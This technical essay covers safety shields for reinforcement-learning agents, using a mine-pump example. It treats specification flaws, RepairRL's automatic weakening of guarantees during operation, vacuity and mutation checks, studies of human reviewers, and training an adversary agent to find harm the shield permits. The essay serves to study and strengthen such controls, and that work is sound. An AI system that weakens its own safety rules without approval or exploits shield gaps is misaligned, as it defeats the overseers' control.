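A specification can also be realizable for a bad reason. It counts as satisfied whenever its assumptions are violated, so a controller can sometimes satisfy it by forcing the environment to violate them. A specification is well-separated if the system can never do this.

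Take a mine with no methane, keep guarantee 1 and assumption 1 (two successive pumping steps end high water), and add two lines:

```
assumption:  G F highwater     (water keeps seeping in)
guarantee:   G F ¬pump         (the motor always gets another rest)
```

A sensible controller pumps until the water drops and then rests the motor. But a controller that pumps at every step also satisfies the specification. From step 3 onwards the water is never high, so the new assumption is false and the motor never has to rest.

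This has happened outside toy examples. *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) describes a forklift that sometimes stopped and did not move again. The engineers had their tool label every transition of the controller with the reason for including it. They used the labels to find the cause, then rewrote one of the rules. They noted that an automatic check for such cases would have helped.

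Klein and Pnueli had already proposed such a check. *Realizability Is Not Enough* (Conner, Luzier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar one to specifications for robots, including a small drone. The program drops the system's safety rules and replaces its goals with one that no system can meet. If the system can still win from a reachable state, it must be winning by forcing the environment to break an assumption. The program can then reduce the assumptions to a smallest set that causes the problem. In the pump example, constant pumping still wins after the replacement, and the set would contain assumption 1 and the new assumption. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language and its tools, calls the problem common.

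A reported case isn't always an error, so an engineer has to look at each one. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) notes that such a win may be intended, for example after an input that the assumptions permit but that could never occur where the system will operate.

Repairing a specification can introduce the problem. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel discuss an arbiter that gives two devices access to a shared bus. The arbiter must eventually grant every request and never grant access while the bus is locked. The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked. One repair they suggest after a lock has occurred is to assume only that the bus is unlocked whenever a device has access. They count the resulting specification as realizable with every guarantee intact.

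But suppose a device makes a request and the bus then stays locked forever. If the arbiter never grants the request, it breaks a guarantee while the assumption holds. If it grants the request while the bus is locked, it breaks the other guarantee and the assumption in the same step, so it meets the specification only because the assumption is broken. The alternative assumption, that a locked bus always eventually becomes available again, avoids this flaw because the arbiter can wait until the bus is available.

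This matters for a shield because the winning region includes every state from which the system can win, whether by keeping the guarantees or by forcing the environment to break an assumption. The shield therefore allows some actions only because they would leave the environment with no move that the assumptions permit, even though a real mine will still make some move.

### RepairRL: changing the specification during operation

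Engineers cannot foresee every broken assumption, so Georgescu and colleagues built a system, RepairRL, that changes the specification while the agent is running. When its environment checker finds a broken assumption, it pauses the agent and starts the repair program described earlier, which has two parts. A learner called ILASP constructs logical rules from examples (a technique known as inductive logic programming), and a synthesis program tests whether the resulting specification is realizable. The repair has four steps:

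1. The learner weakens the assumptions until they permit the trace that broke them.
2. The synthesis program tests whether some controller can still keep all the guarantees. If so, it computes a new shield and the repair ends here.
3. If not, it produces a counterstrategy, and the learner weakens the guarantees until that counterstrategy no longer forces a violation. This step may take several rounds.
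4. The synthesis program computes a shield from the new specification, and the agent resumes.

When high water and methane coincide in the mine, the learner can simply remove assumption 2. The original guarantees then conflict, and the program replaces the first one with a weaker rule:

```
G((highwater ∧ ¬methane) → X pump)
```

The pump no longer has to run after a step with both signals, so guarantee 2 can keep it off.

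The checker cannot detect when a liveness assumption is violated, but one version of the mine pump needs such an assumption. This version requires that high water always eventually clears, but methane could last forever and keep the pump off. Georgescu and colleagues therefore had to add the assumption `G F(¬methane ∧ X ¬methane)`, which means that two consecutive steps without methane occur infinitely often. The checker can only warn that no such pair has occurred for a long time, and the warning doesn't immediately start a repair.

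The water keeps rising while the agent waits for the repair program, and Georgescu and colleagues note that the repair loop can be slow for large specifications. Somebody therefore has to decide beforehand whether the pump stays on or off during the wait.

### What the soundness theorem covers

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repair is sound. If the original specification was realizable and a trace broke its assumptions, the repaired specification has four properties:

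- The new assumptions permit the trace.
- Some controller can keep the new guarantees whenever the new assumptions hold.
- The new assumptions permit every trace that the old ones permitted.
- The new guarantees permit every trace that the old ones permitted.

The last property prevents the repair from adding new bans but doesn't limit what it may newly allow. If the program replaced every assumption and guarantee with "true", all four properties would hold and the shield would never block anything. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel point this out about their own, very similar conditions. In practice, RepairRL tries small changes first and reaches "true" only if every stronger candidate fails.

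The theorem is therefore stated in terms of the old specification and the trace that violated it. Neither records what people wanted to prevent, so the proof can't show whether the new guarantees still prevent it.

### Results in the mine and in Seaquest

In the mine experiment, high water and methane coincided only during testing. Most of the agents used DQN, a standard learning algorithm. Two others, CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, learned to keep violations rare without a shield. All rewards are negative because the simulator only gives penalties.

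| Method | Success in training | Success in testing | Reward in testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller, original specification | 100% | 0% | −821 |
| Fixed controller, weakened specification | 100% | 100% | −1,018 |
| DQN without a shield | 0% | 0% | −672 |
| DQN with an unchanged shield | 100% | 0% | −747 |
| DQN with RepairRL | 100% | 100% | −765 |
| CPO | 100% | 1% | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 100% | 1% | −691 |

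RepairRL was the only learning method that succeeded in testing. Its costs were about a quarter lower than those of the fixed controller that also succeeded, and only slightly higher than those of the unchanged shield.

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because success means satisfying the weakened guarantees, the same formulas that RepairRL's shield enforces after the repair. The score does not measure how high the water rose while methane kept the pump off. A DQN agent with a shield built in advance from the weakened guarantees would probably have succeeded too, but the mine experiment did not include one.

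The Seaquest experiment did include such a shield. The original specification assumed that the submarine loses one unit of oxygen per step under water, but in testing it lost two units per step once the level had dropped to 48. The submarine ran out of oxygen in practically every test episode with the unchanged shield, but never with RepairRL or the shield repaired in advance. RepairRL's average reward was 59 and that of the shield repaired in advance was 76, but with five training runs each and standard errors of 20 and 14, the difference may be chance. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also never ran out of oxygen, but their average rewards were only about 20.

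RepairRL logged the repair in Seaquest. The original specification required the submarine to keep rescuing divers in four depth zones. With oxygen running out faster, the submarine could no longer do this safely, so the program deleted the guarantees for two of the zones and then reported success.

### Why a repair does not reveal an unnamed hazard

A broken assumption shows engineers that the environment has done something they had ruled out. They can rule out only what the specification has propositions to describe. In the mine example, the specification included the propositions `highwater` and `methane`, and assumption 2 was that they are never true at the same time.

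Seaquest is an even clearer case. The full specification already had a proposition, `faster_rate`, for the faster loss of oxygen, a rule that the level then drops by two units per step, and an assumption that `faster_rate` never becomes true. Because the engineers had already written down that oxygen can run out twice as fast, the repair program only had to remove the assumption that this never happens.

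A pump running dry, by contrast, breaks no assumption, so it never starts a repair. Even if some other event started one, the learner could build new formulas only from the existing propositions and could not add `lowwater`.

Wrong labels can also hide a broken assumption. If the methane sensor is badly placed, high water and explosive gas can be present together while the trace still satisfies assumption 2.

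The absence of violations reported by a checker is therefore weak evidence of safety. After a year without a repair, engineers know that the assumptions held as far as the labels could show. This is useful, but it is no reason to shorten the search for hazards.

### Who should approve a weaker guarantee

Georgescu and colleagues describe the repair as autonomous, "without manual specification rewriting", but somebody had to decide which of the pump's guarantees to weaken. Logically, weakening either one would have repaired the specification. They weakened the high-water rule because they assumed that pumping after methane is highly dangerous.

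Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel illustrate the difficulty by replacing the propositions' names with letters. One possible repair keeps `G(a → X c)` and the other keeps `G(b → X ¬c)`, and nothing in the formulas favours either. They argue that once a reader learns that *a* is high water, *b* is methane and *c* is the pump, the rule about methane is clearly the one to keep. They conclude that a program should return both candidates and leave the choice to somebody who knows the domain.

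Even that choice depends on facts that no proposition in the specification represents, such as whether anyone is underground. If the mine is empty, a flood costs money and an explosion may cost much more, but if miners are trapped below rising water, keeping the pump off could kill them.

The person who approves the change should therefore be responsible for the hazard that the old guarantee covered. In the mine, that is probably the safety manager. The engineers who train the agent know the software better, but they benefit when the shield blocks fewer actions.

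A pump controller may have to act within seconds, before anyone can approve a repair. The safety manager can settle foreseeable conflicts in advance, for example by letting the program suspend the high-water rule when methane is present but never weaken the methane rule. For any other conflict, the controller could switch to a fixed emergency response, such as stopping the pump and sounding the evacuation alarm, until someone has reviewed the proposed repair.

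RepairRL's log would help with that review, because it lists the broken assumption and every guarantee that the program removed or weakened. The entries need translating first, because a manager could easily approve the removal of `GF(rescues3)` without realizing that the submarine no longer has to rescue divers in the third zone. Removing that guarantee lowers the score in a video game, but on a real rescue mission somebody should have to confirm the removal.

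An approval should also have an end date. The published procedure only weakens a specification and has no step for restoring a guarantee. If a faulty sensor reports methane for a single step while the water is high, the high-water rule stays weakened even after an electrician replaces the sensor.

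## Automated checks on a specification that yields a shield

When the synthesis program returns a shield, engineers know that some controller can satisfy the formulas. The formulas may still be wrong, though. Guarantee 1, for example, yields a shield even without its G. Engineers can therefore run further checks on the specification. Most of these come from hardware and software verification, and different checks catch different errors.

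### Rules that never apply

Suppose the safety manager wants an alarm whenever high water and methane coincide, and an engineer adds a proposition `alarm` and a fourth guarantee:

```
guarantee 4:   G((highwater ∧ methane) → X alarm)
```

The synthesis program accepts the new line. But assumption 2 rules out high water and methane at the same time, so the formula holds on every trace the assumptions allow, even if the alarm never sounds. Such a formula is vacuous, meaning that it holds only because the situation it covers never occurs.

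A program can detect this by replacing `alarm` with `false`, which makes the rule stricter, and testing whether anything changes. No trace can satisfy `X false`, so the stricter rule forbids high water and methane together. The program then searches for a trace that satisfies the assumptions but violates the stricter rule. It finds none, so `alarm` contributes nothing to the formula and the program reports the rule as vacuous. In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection in general as a search for properties that still hold in a model after being strengthened.

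Beer and colleagues proposed an efficient vacuity check for a restricted set of formulas in 1997, and Kupferman and Vardi later extended it to more expressive ones. Both checks require a finished design as well as a specification. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* adapts the check to specifications without a design, which is what engineers have before they compute a shield.

The engineer shouldn't just delete a vacuous rule. The safety manager wanted the alarm for the case that assumption 2 excludes, so the report shows that the manager and the engineer disagree about what can happen in the mine. One solution is to put the alarm rule in a separate specification with no assumptions. A controller can always satisfy the rule there, since nothing prevents the alarm from sounding.

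A vacuity check can also catch a missing G. Without the G, `highwater → X pump` applies only at step 1. If the specification states that the water starts low, the rule has no effect, and the check reports it. Without that assumption, the water may be high at step 1, so the rule has some effect and the check does not report it, even though the shield does not enforce the rule from step 2 onwards. In general, a rule passes if it affects at least one trace.

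Published yields vary widely. According to Beer and colleagues, typically 20 per cent of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, quote that figure but report a much lower yield. They checked 258 requirements for ten software components from the car-parts maker Bosch. Eight components had no vacuous requirements, one was too large for the program's memory, and one contained an error. A lower yield is to be expected because Bosch's engineers had already reviewed these requirements, whereas Beer and colleagues were describing first runs.

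The error at Bosch was a wrongly formalized requirement. Requirement 71 applied when the accelerator pedal was at 0 and the driver was braking. Requirement 3 gave the pedal's range as "between 0 and 100", but its formal version excluded both endpoints, so the pedal could never be at 0. More than 60 requirements separated the two. A requirements engineer had reviewed the formal version without noticing the problem. After the program reported requirement 71, Post and colleagues found and fixed the error in only about half an hour.

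If a shield's specification had assumed that range, every driver who took a foot off the accelerator would have violated the assumption, and the shield's guarantees would no longer have held.

Maoz and Shalom (2020, *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*) built a program that checks for vacuity in whole lines of a GR(1) specification and in individual values of a variable, such as the pedal's 0. They found that vacuities were common in benchmarks from the literature. The program also computes a vacuity core, which shows what makes a line vacuous. For the alarm rule, the core would be assumption 2.

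Certora's *Checking Specifications*, a guide to its software for verifying blockchain programs, describes a simpler version of this check. The software adds an always-false statement to the end of each rule. If the rule still passes, no input reaches that statement. Certora notes that in practice this often results from a combination of requirements, as it did at Bosch.

Engineers can also run a vacuity check on recorded runs, or traces. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) defines part of a formula as irrelevant to a trace if replacing that part with anything else doesn't change whether the trace satisfies the formula. If a month's log from the mine contains no methane, the log satisfies guarantee 2 whatever the pump did. A count of zero violations therefore means little unless the engineer also reports how often the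 guarantee applied.

In an example from the same paper, a car must, within 10 seconds, either exceed a speed of 100 or begin a 10-second period in which it exceeds 80 at some point. The first option is superfluous, because a car going faster than 100 is also going faster than 80. A program can't detect this if it treats the two speed conditions as unrelated propositions. Similarly, the synthesis program needed assumption 3 to rule out the water in the sump being both high and low at once.

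### Lines the shield does not need

Assumption 1, that two successive pumping steps end high water, excludes some traces, so it is not vacuous, but the shield does not need it. An engineer can find this out by deleting each assumption in turn and rerunning the synthesis. No shield exists without assumption 2, but removing assumption 1 leaves the shield unchanged, because the pump's next setting depends only on the current signals, which assumption 2 keeps from conflicting.

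The engineer should then ask why somebody wrote assumption 1. Its author presumably cared about the water level, but no guarantee mentions the level after pumping. If the engineer adds the guarantee `G F ¬highwater`, which requires that high water always eventually clears, assumption 1 becomes necessary, because without it the water can stay high forever even if the pump keeps running. An unnecessary assumption can therefore be a sign that somebody forgot to write a guarantee.

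An unnecessary assumption can disable a safety rule. If the pump's motor burns out, assumption 1 is violated and the methane rule no longer applies. If the engineer deletes the assumption, the rule still applies after the motor fails, but the check on that assumption was also the only warning of the failure. The engineer can keep the warning by moving the assumption out of the specification and into a separate monitor that alerts the operators.

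Deleting several assumptions at once can leave a specification that yields no shield. Suppose a specification contains both assumption 2 and `G ¬methane`, either of which is enough for a shield. Each will test as unnecessary while the other is kept, but the specification still needs one of them. The engineer therefore has to delete one assumption and repeat the test before considering the next. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) addresses superfluous assumptions for programs that generate assumptions automatically.

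Guarantees can be redundant too. Suppose the specification contains these two lines:

```
G(highwater → X pump)
G((highwater ∧ X ¬methane) → X pump)
```

The second line follows from the first, so deleting it changes nothing. Whoever wrote it probably meant to exempt the pump from the old rule when methane arrives, and forgot to remove that rule. An engineer who deletes the redundant line would therefore be deleting the intended rule.

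Maoz and Shalom found that removing vacuous lines can make synthesis considerably faster, which is another reason to run these checks. In *On Well-Separation of GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Ringert (2016) tested 79 specifications for a related flaw, which lets a controller satisfy the specification by forcing the environment to break an assumption. They found that the flaw was common.

Testing whether an assumption is necessary does not test whether it is true. Assumption 2 is doubtful in a real mine, but it passes the test because no shield exists without it.

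### Changing one line at a time

Software testers use mutation to find out whether their tests are any good. They make a small change to a program, called a mutant, and see whether any test fails. An engineer can do the same with a specification, using short traces that somebody has marked as acceptable or not. Suppose the mine has three of them:

- Trace 1 has high water with the pump off, then the pump on. It is acceptable.
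- Trace 2 has high water with the pump off, then the pump still off. It is not acceptable.
- Trace 3 has methane for two steps with the pump off. It is acceptable.

The original specification gives the right verdict on all three. The engineer now changes one line at a time, recomputes the shield and runs the traces again:

| Change | Synthesis | Trace with a changed verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Delete guarantee 1 | new shield | trace 2 |
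| Delete guarantee 2 | new shield | none |
| Delete the G from guarantee 1 | new shield | none |
| Delete the X from guarantee 2 | no shield | not needed |
| Delete assumption 1 | same shield | none possible |
| Delete assumption 2 | no shield | not needed |

The engineer could delete the methane rule without any test failing. Trace 3 involves methane, but the pump is off throughout, so it satisfies the specification with or without the rule. A trace in which the pump runs during the second step of methane would catch the deletion. The tests also need a trace in which the water rises after step 1 and the pump stays off, to catch the missing G.

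Mutation takes more computation than the previous checks. For a fifty-line specification with three changes to each line, the engineer needs 150 synthesis runs. Some mutants, like the one without assumption 1, are equivalent to the original, so no trace can distinguish them from it.

An engineer can also change the system and keep the specification fixed. Ball and Kupferman explain in *Vacuity in Testing* that if a system still satisfies a changed specification, part of the specification plays no role. But if a changed system still satisfies the specification, the specification doesn't cover the part of the system that changed. Kupferman (2006) argues in *Sanity checks in formal verification* that the same analysis can deal with both vacuous properties and missing ones.

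The fixed mine controller pumps only after high water. If an engineer changes it to pump also when there is neither high water nor methane, it still satisfies both guarantees, so the specification does not determine whether the pump runs in that case. This would be a gap in ordinary verification, but a shield's designers leave the choice to the agent on purpose so that it can save money. The coverage result is still useful as a list of everything the agent may do. Only a person can judge whether each item should be allowed. For example, a mechanic who reads that the pump may always run when there is no high water and no methane could well object that it shouldn't run if the sump is empty.

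*Static coverage in deductive software verification*, a paper from Amazon, obtains coverage from proofs. A verifier that proves code meets its specification can record which facts and which parts of the code the proof used. Unused facts may be redundant, and the specification does not constrain unused code. The method can also reveal contradictory assumptions, from which a verifier can prove anything. The paper reports useful warnings on a large body of real code in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification.

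Deleting or slightly changing parts of a specification does not add rules about hazards it omits. No mutant of the mine pump specification has a rule about low water, so the traces can be enough to detect every mutant even if none of the traces covers that hazard.

### Traces judged by a person

The traces used for mutation also let a safety manager who can't read LTL help check the specification. The manager can look at three steps of pumping and decide whether they are acceptable. A program then runs each trace through the automaton built from the formulas and compares the result with the manager's verdict.

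In the next table, "on" and "off" refer to the pump, and a step with no signal listed has neither high water nor methane. A rule that refers to a step after the end of a trace counts as kept.

| Trace | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Manager | Guarantees 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | high water, off | on | | acceptable | kept |
| 2 | high water, off | off | | not acceptable | broken |
| 3 | methane, off | methane, off | | acceptable | kept |
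| 4 | methane, off | methane, on | | not acceptable | broken |
| 5 | off | high water, off | off | not acceptable | broken |
| 6 | on | methane, on | off | not acceptable | kept |
| 7 | methane, off | on | | acceptable | broken |
| 8 | high water and methane, off | methane, on | | not acceptable | no verdict, as assumption 2 is broken |
| 9 | on | on | on | acceptable | kept |

The formulas match the manager's judgments on six of the nine traces. Traces 6 and 7 show that the methane rule acts one step late. Showing the manager trace 8, a case that the specification leaves to chance, may be more persuasive than reading out assumption 2.

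The table is also useful for checking a repair. Suppose the engineer replaces both guarantees with the same-step rules `G(highwater → pump)` and `G(methane → ¬pump)`. Traces 6 and 7 now get the right verdict, but trace 1 gets the wrong one, because the pump is off in the step when the water becomes high. The manager has to decide whether a one-step delay is acceptable. If it is, the new high-water rule is stricter than necessary. If it isn't, the manager's verdict on trace 1 was a mistake.

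Nine traces cover very few of the possibilities, since three propositions allow 512 traces of three steps and more than a billion of ten steps. People also tend to think of the same cases the engineer had in mind when writing the formula. Having a program choose the traces helps with both problems.

### A trace that separates two formulas

An engineer who is unsure which of two formulas is right can have a program find a trace that satisfies one but not the other, as Saha and colleagues' system does for competing translations. The program runs the formulas' automata side by side on all traces of one step, then all traces of two steps, and so on. It stops at the first trace that only one automaton accepts. If no such trace exists, the formulas are equivalent and the engineer can use either.

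The two candidates for the methane rule are

```
late rule:        G(methane → X ¬pump)
same-step rule:   G(methane → ¬pump)
```

A single step can distinguish the same-step rule from the late rule. If methane is present while the pump is on, the trace breaks the same-step rule but not the late rule, which applies only from the next step. The program can display this step for the safety manager to judge. If the manager accepts it, the same-step rule is eliminated. Otherwise, the late rule is eliminated.

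But both candidates could be wrong. The engineer can find out by asking about a second trace that separates them in the opposite direction, with methane and the pump off at step 1, then clear air and the pump on at step 2. The late rule forbids this and the same-step rule allows it. The two answers together point to one of four rules:

| Pump on while methane is present for one step | Pump on one step after methane | A rule that fits both answers |
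|---|---|---|
| not acceptable | acceptable | `G(methane → ¬pump)` |
| acceptable | not acceptable | `G(methane → X ¬pump)` |
| not acceptable | not acceptable | `G(methane → (¬pump ∧ X ¬pump))` |
| acceptable | acceptable | `G((methane ∧ X methane) → X ¬pump)` |

The rule in the third row keeps the pump off while methane is present and for one step afterwards, perhaps because gas lingers near the switch. The rule in the last row stops the pump only if methane lasts for a second step, which might suit a sensor that often gives false readings. In both cases, an engineer who asked only the first question would have settled for one of the original candidates.

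Two rules can disagree on a trace only because of where it ends. In LTLf with the usual X, the shortest trace that separates the two rules is a single step with methane and the pump off. It breaks the late rule only because no further step follows. A manager would surely call this trace acceptable and so eliminate the late rule, but for a reason unrelated to when the pump should stop. The engineer can avoid this by using the weak next, which doesn't require a further step.

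Even with a well-chosen trace, the answer is only as reliable as the judgment of the person who gives it.

### Learning the formula from the answers

A program can also start with every formula up to a certain size, rather than just two candidates, and eliminate the wrong ones by asking questions. Roy and Huang (2026) built such a learner for LTLf in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. The person answering, called the teacher, knows which behaviour is right but does not need to read or write formulas.

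The learner begins with ten traces that the teacher has labelled as acceptable or not. It lists all the formulas up to a size limit that agree with these labels and takes a smallest one as its hypothesis. Then it repeats three steps:

1. It picks a rival formula from the list and computes a trace on which the rival and the hypothesis differ. If there is none, it drops the rival without asking anything.
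2. It asks the teacher to label the trace. This is a membership query.
3. It removes every formula that disagrees with the label. If the hypothesis is among them, the rival becomes the new hypothesis.

A label shows whether a trace is acceptable but not why, so the learner can also ask the teacher questions in ordinary language. At the first level, the teacher selects the kind of problem, such as something missing, something that should not happen, or events in the wrong order. At the second level, the teacher describes the requirement, for example that a delivery must follow every pickup, and a translator turns this into a formula. Roy and Huang assumed the translation was given and did not test it.

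In one example, a robot must deliver each object before it picks up the next. The learner needed 16 labelled traces to find the right formula with a hint about deliveries, and 20 without it.

The learner has three proven guarantees. First, the final formula agrees with every label. Second, if the right formula is within the size limit and the learner compares its hypothesis with all remaining rivals, it ends with a formula equivalent to the right one. Not counting the initial traces, this takes fewer queries than there are formulas with different meanings. Third, if the finished formula agrees with the teacher's labels on *P* fresh random traces, then with confidence 1 − δ it is wrong on at most a fraction ln(1/δ)/*P* of traces drawn in the same way. For 60 traces and 95 per cent confidence, the limit is about 5 per cent.

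Roy and Huang tested the learner on 36 target formulas, with a program that knew the target acting as the teacher. For 20 of the targets, any sequence of events could occur. The other 16 concerned small simulated environments, such as one in which a taxi has to collect a passenger. The learner found a correct formula in all 180 runs in which it compared all rivals. Including the initial traces, it used an average of 16.2 labelled traces for the unrestricted targets and 12.5 for those in environments. The most difficult run took 32 traces.

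One of the targets, `G(a → X b)`, has the same form as guarantee 1. Targets of that size needed an average of 15.7 labels when any trace was possible, which a safety manager could provide in a short afternoon. But joining the two pump guarantees produces a formula larger than any target in the tests, where the largest had seven parts, counting operators and propositions. When the size limit rose to nine, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas and used 3.4 gigabytes of memory. An engineer would probably have to learn the rules one at a time, and the manager would have to judge each trace by one rule while ignoring the others.

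The learner did much worse when it compared its hypothesis with only three rivals before stopping. It succeeded in between 40 and 64 of 80 runs in the simulated environments, depending on how it ordered the rivals. The final random test caught few of these failures. Of 135 wrong formulas, a test of 60 random traces exposed 3 and a test of 300 exposed 21. The formulas that escaped differed from the target on at most 0.2 per cent of random traces. A fatal combination of water, gas and pumping could easily be that rare, so a low error rate on random traces is poor evidence that a shield is safe.

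Restricting the learner's questions to behavior that is possible in a model also hides some differences between formulas. In the taxi world, "eventually deliver the passenger" and "eventually pick up the passenger and then deliver" are equivalent, because no delivery can happen without a pickup. In a mine model that includes assumption 2, the learner could never ask about high water and methane together, so it could not distinguish the alarm rule from a formula that is always true. Because it tries smaller formulas first, it would probably drop the alarm rule.

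The experiments covered wrong hints but not wrong labels. A wrong hint did no harm when the learner used it only to decide which rival formulas to try first. When the learner used wrong first-level hints to narrow the list of formulas, it succeeded in 74 of 100 unrestricted runs and 43 of 80 runs in environments. With wrong second-level hints, it succeeded in 58 of 100 unrestricted runs.

Roy and Huang leave wrong labels and a study with human users to future work. The learner removes every formula that disagrees with a label and never restores one, so a single wrong label would presumably remove the correct formula permanently. The learner may then run out of formulas, which would at least reveal an error, or return a formula that fits the wrong label. An engineer could reduce this risk by having important traces labeled twice, on different days.

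### Hazards without a proposition

The specification without a low-water rule lets the pump run dry, yet it passes every one of these checks. It has no line about low water for the vacuity and redundancy checks to flag or for mutation to delete. All the formulas that a program can compare or a learner can list use only `highwater`, `methane` and `pump`, so none of them can distinguish a pump running in an empty sump from one running in a half-full sump.

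In trace 9 of the manager's table, the pump runs for three steps with neither high water nor methane. The manager called this acceptable, which is right if the sump is half full and wrong if it is empty, but the trace doesn't include the water level. The automated checks compare the specification with itself, with a model or with supplied traces. If none of these distinguishes a half-full sump from an empty one, the checks can't either, however much computation they use.

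Engineers can make people more likely to notice a missing label by showing them the raw readings next to the labels. In the simulated mine, trace 9 could appear as three steps with the pump on and the water level at zero. Roy and Huang's learner includes the question "Does anything happen that should not happen?", and a pump mechanic who saw those readings would probably say yes. Before the learner could use that answer, somebody would have to add `lowwater`, define it and restart the checks.

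## Human review and testing of the shielded agent

Automated checks can't add a missing proposition, so a person has to notice that the shield allows something dangerous and then add the proposition. Engineers can look for these gaps by asking people to review the specification and by letting an agent explore in simulation what the shield permits.

### How well people judge a formal specification

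Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults to judge specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. (STL is signal temporal logic, an extension of LTL whose rules can refer to numerical measurements and time intervals.) The blue team had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never moved. For each starting position, participants read a specification that constrained blue's movements and chose one of three answers:

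- The specification is valid, because blue wins with every plan that satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because no plan satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because blue can satisfy it and still lose.

Each participant judged 30 cases from a pool of 60. On average they got 45 per cent right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so somebody who approved every one would have scored about 50 per cent.

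Participants tended to err towards approval. They judged valid specifications correctly more often than not, with an effect size of 0.82 (the difference in standard deviations, where 0.8 counts as large), but were wrong more often than right about specifications that allowed blue to lose (−1.12). The specifications that allowed blue to lose matter most for a shield, because they correspond to a formula that permits a harmful run. Siu and colleagues suspect that participants looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it.

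Some participants saw raw formulas, while others saw them translated into indented English text or decision trees. The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the text. The length and nesting of the specification also made no significant difference, at least within the fairly narrow range tested.

Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The 13 who were familiar with formal methods were very confident in both cases. Familiarity correlated only weakly with higher scores (0.28).

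The 45 per cent figure is not a reliable estimate of professional reviewers' error rate, because most participants had just learned the notation and 13 people are too few to say much about experts. Participants also had to check that blue could win as well as that it stayed safe, whereas the reviewer of a shield mostly has to check safety. The bias towards approval probably generalizes better. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed Greenman and colleagues' data on LTL errors, they similarly found that people had more trouble recognizing that a trace broke a formula than that it satisfied one.

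Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve the results in a follow-up, also called *STL*. Their 55 participants each judged ten specifications for a similar game, with only two possible answers, valid or invalid. Two of the three groups had to draw three runs that satisfied a specification and won before calling it valid, or one run that satisfied it and lost before calling it invalid. For one of these groups, a program rejected runs that broke the specification.

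| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Judgment only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Had to draw runs, no feedback | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Had to draw runs, with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance, so the extra time improved accuracy little, if at all. Without feedback, 34 per cent of the runs did not satisfy the specification. When the specification was invalid, the runs in that group that satisfied it accompanied wrong answers more often than right ones. This makes sense, because three winning runs do not rule out a losing one.

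### Asking for a harmful trace

A reviewer asked whether the mine pump specification is acceptable will tend to say yes. These results suggest that an engineer could instead ask the reviewer to describe a run of the mine that the shield would allow but in which somebody gets hurt or something breaks.

One participant in the follow-up study came up with this approach on their own: "I imagined my robot was 'suicidal' and was trying to get tagged." Hurley and colleagues recommend training reviewers to find cases where a system meets its requirements but violates the intent. They also wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for such cases in their work, would do better than experts in logic. Neither study required participants to search for harm without the option of approving, so the benefit of doing so is untested.

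The engineer can make the search easier by taking the logic out of it. The reviewer describes the run in raw readings, and a program computes the labels and tests them against the formulas. The mine's staff might propose these four runs:

| Proposed run | Original specification | Possible revision |
|---|---|---|
| The water stays above the mark for three steps with the pump off | forbidden | none |
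| The pump runs for three steps in an empty sump | allowed | add `lowwater` |
| The pump runs with 6 per cent methane at its switch and clear air at the sensor | allowed | move the sensor |
| The controller keeps sending "on" to a burnt-out motor as the water rises | guarantees kept, assumption 1 broken | add `flood` and an alarm |

A mechanic can think of the second run without having heard of LTL. The program's answer also prevents the common mistake of drawing a run that the specification forbids.

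If reviewers find nothing, the record should state who searched, for how long and what they tried. An engineer can measure how reliably the reviewers find faults by planting some, for example by secretly deleting the methane rule from one copy of the specification and changing a threshold in another. If the reviewers find only two of five planted faults, they have probably missed real ones too.

A harmful run can also serve as training data. *CEDAR* (2026) describes a system for Minecraft agents that learns automata from counterexamples supplied by a person. The system needed eight counterexamples for "sleep at night", five for "mining only at night" and four for staying in a certain kind of forest. One of the paper's authors supplied all the counterexamples, so the experiment does not show how far two people would agree. The paper also warns that a wrong counterexample can teach the system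 the wrong specification.

### A harm measure from outside the specification

People may overlook a harmful run that a simulation would reach within minutes. But a simulation reveals an omission from the specification only if it measures harm independently of that specification.

Many experiments with shields count violations of the property that the shield enforces. *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that its shielded agents never collided and attributes this to the shield's soundness. Such a count must be zero as long as the conditions of the guarantee hold, regardless of what the property leaves out.

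The count can still help test the software and the model. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), the shields came from a model learned from data, so counting the agent's visits to a pit tested whether that model was good enough. Pranger and Könighofer recorded a few slips into lava with shields that tolerated risks of 0.01 and 0.001, as one would expect. In both experiments, though, the researchers already knew that the pit or the lava was the danger.

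For the mine, an independent measure should use physical quantities and the list of losses, and someone other than the author of the formulas should write it. These three would be a start:

| Harm measure in the simulator | What the specification uses | What a mismatch can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The pump needs more water than the sump holds | nothing | an omitted hazard |
| The motor turns while gas at the switch is above 5 per cent | `methane` and the command to the pump | a badly placed sensor or a late rule |
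| The water reaches the danger level | `highwater` and the command to the pump | a dead motor or a pump that is too weak |

The simulator must therefore contain more than the shield's model. It needs the actual gas concentration as well as the sensor's reading, and the motor's movement as well as the command sent to it. If it computed harm from the labels `methane` and `pump`, it would repeat every error in them.

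### Training an agent to find harm

With such a simulator, the engineer can train an adversary, an agent whose only goal is to cause harm from behind the shield:

1. Build a simulator with physical detail that the shield's model lacks, and add the harm measures.
2. Place a new agent behind the shield and reward it each time a harm measure registers harm.
3. Replay the most harmful runs with the raw readings visible, and have somebody who knows the mine explain each one.
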